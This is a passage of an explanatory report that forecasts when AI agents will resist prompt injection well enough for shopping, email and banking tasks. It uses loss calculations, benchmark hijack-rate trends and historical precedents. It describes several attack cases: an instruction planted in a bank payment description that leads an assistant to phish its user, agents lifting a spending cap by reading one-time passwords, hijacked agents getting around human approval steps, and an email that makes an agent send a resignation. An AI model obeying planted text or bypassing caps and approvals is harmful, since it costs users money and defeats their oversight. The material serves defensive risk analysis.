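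An attacker who can write directly to an agent doesn't need search results. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) of the security company Blue41 describe testing a bank's assistant by sending a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the instruction and could be made to deliver a personalized phishing message.

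There is much less evidence of actual losses. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cited sources at several banks who said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. An agent can do that by mistake, so the report doesn't establish that anyone had hijacked the agents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking anything. A reported flaw shows what an attacker could do, but not how often users lose money.

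### Calculating a tolerable rate

These quantities combine into an expected loss:

expected loss per year = N × s × h × c

N is the number of pages and messages the agent reads in a year, s is the share that are hostile, h is the hijack rate per hostile item, and c is the average cost of a hijack after any safeguards have limited the damage. If the user will accept an expected loss of L, the highest tolerable hijack rate is

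h = L / (N × s × c)

The table applies this to two imaginary agents. The shopping assistant can spend at most $50 and has no access to email. The other agent reads its user's email and can move money between bank accounts. All figures except those in the last two rows are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| | Shopping assistant | Email and bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pages and messages read per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
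| Hostile share | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hostile items met per year | 1 | 10 |
| Average cost of a hijack | $50 | $20,000 |
| Acceptable expected loss per year | $1 | $1 |
| Highest tolerable hijack rate | 2% | 0.0005% |
| Independent attempts without a success needed to show it | 150 | 600,000 |

The tolerable hijack rates for the two agents differ by a factor of 4,000. A hijack of the second agent costs 400 times as much, and that agent faces ten times as many attacks because anyone who knows the user's address can send it an email. Accepting a loss of $10 a year instead of $1 would raise both rates tenfold and leave the ratio unchanged.

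The share of pages that are hostile is the least certain input. The share assumed for the shopping assistant is about 12 times the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, to allow for attacks their search missed. At the rate they measured, the assistant would visit a hostile page about once in 12 years, and a hijack rate of up to 25% would be tolerable. If one page in 100 were hostile, the highest tolerable hijack rate would be 0.02%.

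Some leading models already meet the 2% limit in developers' tests, where the attacks are probably much stronger than most on the web. But the tolerable rate for the email and bank agent is 0.0005%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rate on computer use is 140 times that, at 0.07% per attempt. The test that measured it had 2,800 attempts in only 14 scenarios, which is too few to confirm a rate as low as 0.0005%.

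A structural limit that prevented 99% of the losses from hijacks would raise the tolerable rate for the email and bank agent to 0.05%. Showing that the agent meets that rate would take 6,000 independent attempts without a success, instead of 600,000.

An average hijack rate doesn't show whether losses will arrive together. As Anthropic points out, one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. A developer with a million users might therefore see almost no losses for months and then thousands in a day. The expected loss is the same as if the hijacks were spread out, but the developer would need enough money to cover that day's losses and a way to stop the agents quickly.

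### When a spending cap fails

The shopping assistant's limit holds only if the agent can't change the spending cap. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that nine of ten frontier models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed the user's policy and lifted the cap when they could read the one-time passwords in the user's email. Connecting a shopping assistant to an inbox can therefore turn a possible loss of $50 into a much larger one.

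*I-HITL* (2026), a study of agents that need human approval for some actions, found that a hijacked agent could often get around the approval step. No attack succeeded against the Claude models, but the paper's main recommendation was to make approval secure regardless of which tools the agent can use. A one-time password sent to an inbox that the agent can read does not meet that standard.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the password manager 1Password can fill in a login directly, so Claude never receives the password or one-time code.

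A cap also doesn't stop thefts below it, such as the $3 licence key. Attackers can profit from these even at very low success rates because attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs €0.02 and a success brings in €3, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 150 works. If a success brings in €1,000, one in 50,000 is enough. These figures leave out the cost of preparing the attack, but an attacker can spread that over many targets.

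### Thresholds in practice

Developers rarely name a hijack rate they would consider safe, but Anthropic's decisions about its Chrome extension give some idea. In the first pilot, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* quotes the company as saying it had to fix some remaining vulnerabilities before general release.

Anthropic later opened the extension's beta to all Max subscribers, when Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards had an attack success rate of 1.4% against an adaptive attacker. Anthropic wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The extension is now available on every paid plan, and Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% with Opus 4.8 in its internal tests. It still strongly advises users not to let the extension manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or process medical information.

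The tests changed between these releases, so the rates are not directly comparable. But Anthropic released a browser agent for limited uses at a hijack rate of around 1%, and still advises against using it for bank accounts at less than a tenth of that rate. This is consistent with the calculation above, where 0.08% is low enough for the shopping assistant but far too high for the agent with bank access.

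No insurer or public body has set a numerical limit that has become standard for agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers cannot price the risk from the model alone, because the same model can cause very different losses for different customers and tasks. It proposes estimating the loss for each monitored task from the agent's recorded actions, the customer's exposure and the value of the assets involved. A person would then review a task only when the expected loss justified the cost of checking it.

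## Turning the trends into dates

Agents could become safe enough to handle a bank account in 2027 or not until after 2100, depending on which record a forecaster extends. Most of that gap comes from assumptions about how quickly hijack rates will halve and how much of each gain stronger attacks will undo.

### How earlier forecasts did

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of AI progress on the prediction platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Three benchmarks measured capabilities, and the fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

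| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Specialized knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only score to fall short of its forecast, though it stayed within the forecasters' 90% range. The mathematics and knowledge scores were above their ranges. Forecasters had not expected a mathematics score of about 50% until 2025.

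The forecast for robustness was not wildly optimistic. It in effect extended the earlier trend, which then stalled. The leaderboard record had been 66.56% since March 2021, and a rise to 70.4% by June 2022 would have meant an error rate that halved about every five years, close to the actual pace between 2017 and 2020.

In the later rounds, the record was 70.7% in June 2023, 73.7% in June 2024 and still 73.7% in June 2025. Steinhardt scored only the mathematics and knowledge forecasts for the second year. Hypermind's forecasters had again expected far too little progress on knowledge, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those on another platform, Metaculus, did well. In a separate tournament, experienced forecasters at first gave a 5% chance that a mathematics score would exceed 55% in 2024, but the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

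The forecasters expected too much progress on robustness, but they missed by only four points, and one question can't show that people usually expect too much. They also expected far too little progress on mathematics, and nobody knows yet whether hijack rates will follow the pattern of mathematics or robustness. Later forecasting exercises offer little help. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 that covered five capability benchmarks and no robustness benchmarks.

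### Extending the classifier record

The best CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 26.3% in April 2024. Getting to 1% would take 4.7 halvings. The table shows when that would happen at each of the leaderboard's past rates of improvement.

| Assumed pace | 10% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 4.7 years, as in 2017–2020 | 2031 | 2046 |
| Halving every 6.2 years, the average for 2017–2024 | 2033 | 2053 |
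| Halving every 9.3 years, as in 2020–2024 | 2037 | 2068 |
| Halving every 8.7 years from December 2026, if the record still stands then | 2039 | 2068 |
| 90% ceiling, with removable error halving every 4.5 years | Never | Never |

With a ceiling, the error rate would reach 11% in about 2042 and then barely move. That ceiling may not apply to agents, so the other rows are more relevant. Their dates differ by 22 years, even though all come from the same leaderboard.

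These dates are extrapolations rather than ordinary predictions. A forecast of 2053 assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements at the same average rate for almost three decades, but the record covers only seven years, and progress has since stopped. A safer conclusion from the table is that 1% error is very unlikely in the next ten years unless someone finds a new method.

### Why two points make no trend

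Within 15 attempts on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. VentureBeat dates the first model's system card to 28 May 2026, and Opus 5 followed about two months later. The halving time is therefore

2 × 0.693 / ln(5.5 / 2.0) = 1.4 months,

or just under six weeks. At that pace the rate would fall to 0.0005%, the limit calculated for an agent with access to email and a bank account, around the end of 2027.

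With so little data, even rounding can change the estimated halving time. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports single-attempt rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5. The unrounded figures could be as far apart as 0.55% and 0.15% or as close as 0.45% and 0.25%, so the halving time could be anywhere from under five weeks to ten weeks.

OpenAI's own tests imply a slower pace. In results published in August, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol in October. If the tests were the same, the rate was halving about every five months. But Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, already had a rate of 2.94% in August. The halving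 time would be about five years if measured from Luna instead of Sol.

OpenAI's models improved faster against attacks typed directly into the chat, where the failure rate fell from about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.01% for GPT-6 Sol. But for an agent that reads web pages and email, the main threat is attacks placed in that content.

The next table lists these pairs alongside the classifier records. The last column gives the time for a tenfold fall, which doesn't depend on where a series starts.

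| Series | Change | Halving time | Tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, September version, Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 | 4.8% to 1.0% | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Gray Swan, July version, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 5.5% to 2.0% | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 3.77% to 2.87% | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| ImageNet classifiers, 2022–2024 | 52.4% to 29.0% | 2 years | 7 years |
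| Gray Swan, July version, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% to 20.0% | About 4 years | About 15 years |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, 2017–2024 | 56.0% to 26.3% | 6.2 years | 21 years |

Two of these rows come from the same test in the same month, and one company's rate fell almost 40 times as fast as the other's. The GPT row assumes three months between the two models, the longest gap that the date of GPT-5.5's system card allows. Using the computer-use test would give a more pessimistic answer, because the rate there rose from 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview to 7.14% for the later Opus 4.8.

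### Allowing for stronger attacks

A simple extrapolation assumes that attackers stand still. In practice, developers report a gain, stronger attacks arrive, and part of the gain disappears. A model of this needs only two extra numbers. The first is a discount d, which is how many times higher the true hijack rate is today than the reported one. The second is the share f of each later gain, counted in halvings, that stronger attacks take back. The time needed to reach a tolerable rate h is then

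t = H / (1 − f) × log₂(d × r / h)

where r is the reported rate and H the reported halving time. Suppose r is 0.07%, Claude Fable 5.1's rate per attempt on computer use in September 2026, h is 0.0005% and H is six weeks. If the true rate is ten times the reported one and stronger attacks take back half of each gain, the agent needs 10.5 halvings at 12 weeks each, or 2.4 years. If f is 1 or more, it never gets there.

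The table applies the formula to three limits from the earlier calculation: 2% for a shopping assistant with a $50 cap, 0.0005% for the email and bank agent, and 0.05% for the same agent behind a structural limit that prevents 99% of the losses. All rows start from Fable 5.1's 0.07%. The six-week pace comes from a different test, so the dates only illustrate the formula.

| Assumptions | 2% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
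|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week halving, reported rates correct, no reversal | Already met | October 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| Six-week halving, true rate 10 times higher, half of gains reversed | Already met | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 |
| Six-week halving, true rate 100 times higher, half of gains reversed | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Six-week halving, true rate 100 times higher, 90% of gains reversed | Late 2028 | Late 2034 | 2042 |
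| True rate 100 times higher, then progress at the classifier pace (5.6 years) | 2036 | 2066 | 2103 |

Multiplying the discount by ten adds only 3.3 halvings, or nine months at an effective pace of 12 weeks per halving. Making the limit ten times stricter has the same effect. Raising the reversed share from 50% to 90% causes a much longer delay, moving the last date from 2029 to 2042, because every remaining halving takes five times as long.

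The evidence is weakest for f. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5's rate rose enough to erase about 87% of its July improvement over Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5's rate also rose, from the 2.8% that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* lists for July to 6.5% in September. In coding, Opus 5 lost far more to the stronger version of Shade than it had gained. But its rates on computer use and in the browser fell when Anthropic retested it in September, and adversarially trained classifiers have lost very little to years of better attacks.

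Comparing an old model on an old test with a new model on a harder one would be an unfair way to judge the new model, but it is closer to what users experience, because they face whatever attacks exist at the time.

In July 2026, the month of Opus 5's good results, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security*. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The company says no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but a model that looks immune on every other test is where a reversal would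 show up.

### Spam, SQL injection and browsers

Image classifiers are not the only precedent. Security engineers have fought other long contests with attackers, and these ended in different ways.

In January 2004, Bill Gates of Microsoft predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Spammers kept adapting and spam never went away, but filters became good enough for most people to stop worrying about it. Google now says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. A miss rate of 0.1% is tolerable because a missed message usually wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. The same rate would be low enough for the shopping assistant but 200 times too high for the email and bank agent.

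The history of SQL injection is more encouraging. SQL is the language that many websites use to query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form field, such as a search box, and the database runs it. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, researchers described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it became rare after another decade of breaches and better defaults. If prompt injection, which got its name in 2022, followed the same timetable, it would peak in the mid-2030s and become rare in the mid-2040s.

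David C, a technical director at the centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection has a complete remedy, the parameterised query, in which a program sends the command and the user's data to the database separately. The database then can't run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token, and a planted instruction is made of the same kind of tokens as the user's request. Training a model to favour the user's instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds a distinction to a system that has none built in.

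He therefore suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is inherently confusable, so designers should limit the damage instead. He likes the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading emails from strangers would then have no more privileges than a stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

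This is a strong argument that nobody will fix prompt injection inside the model the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. It is weaker evidence about how low hijack rates can go. People also receive instructions and information through the same channel, yet a careful employee rarely wires money because a stranger emailed to ask for it. The argument also doesn't rule out designs like CaMeL, which restore the separation between instructions and information outside the model.

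Web browsers may be the closest precedent for those designs. Netscape introduced the same-origin policy in 1995, but Chrome didn't run each website in a separate process by default on desktop computers until 2018. Attackers still find serious flaws in browsers every year, yet people bank online because browser makers made it hard for one bad page to reach the others. That took 23 years, and some AI agents have since let bad pages reach others again. But agent developers don't have to invent the idea of isolating websites again.

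### What companies expect

OpenAI agrees with the centre about the end point. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expects to work on it for years. Its stated goal is for users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, a standard that allows for occasional mistakes.

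Specialists outside the companies had not changed their minds by mid-2026. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organization OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Companies' safeguards also suggest that models will stay vulnerable for some time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft marks untrusted text, runs a detector and uses FIDES, which tracks where information came from so that software can block unsafe actions. Microsoft would have little reason to build all three if it expected its models to become immune soon.

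### The case for a break in the trend

All of these expectations could be too pessimistic. The official and company statements date from December 2025, before the steepest falls in hijack rates, and Fogel spoke before Opus 5's results came out. Hijack rates have since fallen on several tests. On the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers' success rate within 100 attempts fell from 63.0% for Opus 4.5 to 4.8% for Mythos Preview in about five months, halving roughly every six weeks. Success rates fell at about the same pace between a later pair of models on the July benchmark, and faster on computer-use tests.

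There is also a plausible mechanism. OpenAI trained a language model with reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the model can try it in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the attack and try again. Outsiders never see that reasoning. The resulting attacks can steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, an email in the user's inbox caused the agent to send the user's resignation instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently work and ships the new version to users.

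A company with a closed agent can attack it before outsiders do, with better access than they have, and replace the model within weeks. Researchers who defended image classifiers had no comparable advantage, because they usually published the model, which gave attackers its weights and as much time as they wanted. If the company's process works, stronger outside attacks should erase a smaller share of each robustness gain than they did for most published classifier defences.

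The steep gain in mathematics surprised Hypermind's forecasters, and the billion-weight ImageNet classifier raised the record by 11 points in one step. Both are further reasons not to dismiss a break from the trend, since progress that is slow on average can include sudden jumps.

The evidence is still narrow. Nearly all of the steep falls are for one company's models, mostly against attacks developed for earlier ones. OpenAI counts it as a strength that the loop's automated attacker improves whenever the underlying language models do, but this is also a weakness, because outside attackers can use better models too. A real break would mean low attack success rates against new attackers who have adapted to the newest model. The best test of that kind so far, the stronger Shade in coding, went badly for Opus 5. The most encouraging result is that Fable 5.1 had no hijacks in the requests it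 answered itself.

The trend for the best closed agents will therefore probably break, but probably not by enough to make model resistance sufficient for high-stakes work.

### Forecasts by type of deployment

The probabilities in this table are this reference's own estimates, based on weighing the scenarios above, not on a formula. Each assumes that AI companies keep releasing new models and that outsiders can still test them.

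| Deployment | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow behind structural limits | Through 2028, no published attack gets such a system to take a forbidden action just by rewording planted text | 85% |
| Shopping assistant with a $50 cap | By the end of 2027, outsiders' adaptive attacks through the screen succeed in under 2% of attempts against at least one leading agent | 75% |
| Email and bank agent behind strong structural limits | By the end of 2030, the rate is under 0.05% per attempt in such tests | 40% |
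| Email and bank agent relying on the model alone | By the end of 2030, outsiders have shown a rate under 0.0005% per attempt | 5% |
| Research agent whose answers people act on | By the end of 2028, adaptive attacks alter the best model's answer in under 5% of scenarios within 64 attempts | 35% |
| Agent on an open model, facing optimized images | By the end of 2028, an attacker with full access and a budget of 16/255 succeeds in under 20% of attempts | 10% |

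The forecasts concern what attackers can do when they try, not how often agents will be hijacked. Hijacks could be rare simply because criminals found easier targets.

**Fixed workflows.** This forecast assumes that the rules cover the harm in question and that the interpreter has no serious bugs. The designs are still spreading to new settings. James Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another, and EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded in their main test. On another benchmark, the system's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system that protected each agent separately. A single attack that got a forbidden action past correct rules by wording alone would overturn the forecast, but a software bug would not, since developers can fix it.

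**Shopping assistants.** In Gray Swan's competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded overall and 1.1% on computer use, although in most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it. Newer models are probably harder to hijack. The main doubt is whether leading agents click on harmless-looking pop-ups like those of Zhang and colleagues. If pages with those pop-ups were adapted to a leading agent and compromised it in more than 10% of runs, the probability should drop below half. The agent must also be unable to change the cap.

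The 40% estimate for email and bank agents assumes that stronger attacks erase between half and nine-tenths of each gain, which puts the date anywhere from 2027 to 2034. The estimate should rise well above 50% if attack success rates no more than double for two successive models when a new attacker is trained specifically against them. It should fall to about 10% if a model released in 2028 or later has another result like the stronger Shade's 90.93%.

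Relying on the model alone is much less likely to work. Some rows of the reversal table reach 0.0005% before 2030, but only if a pace measured over two months continues for years. If outsiders made about 600,000 independent attempts with attacks adapted to the agent and none hijacked it, that would show the agent had reached this rate, whatever the trend had been.

Structural limits help research agents least because an agent can give a wrong answer without breaking any rule. In October 2026, adapted attacks altered Claude Sonnet 5's answers in 40.6% of scenarios. Getting below 5% would take about three halvings against attackers who adapt each time. If attacks still alter the best model's answers in more than 20% of scenarios when the test is repeated in late 2027, the forecast is probably wrong.

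**Open models and optimized images.** The classifier record applies most directly here. WebMirage succeeded in 91.9% of attempts at this budget, and years of work on classifiers have not stopped attacks at even half that budget. If developers start to train vision encoders against attacks, the success rate will likely fall sharply at first, but probably not to 20%. An open agent that stayed below 20% against an attack designed for it, and could still read small print, would be the clearest sign yet that agents no longer follow the classifier record.
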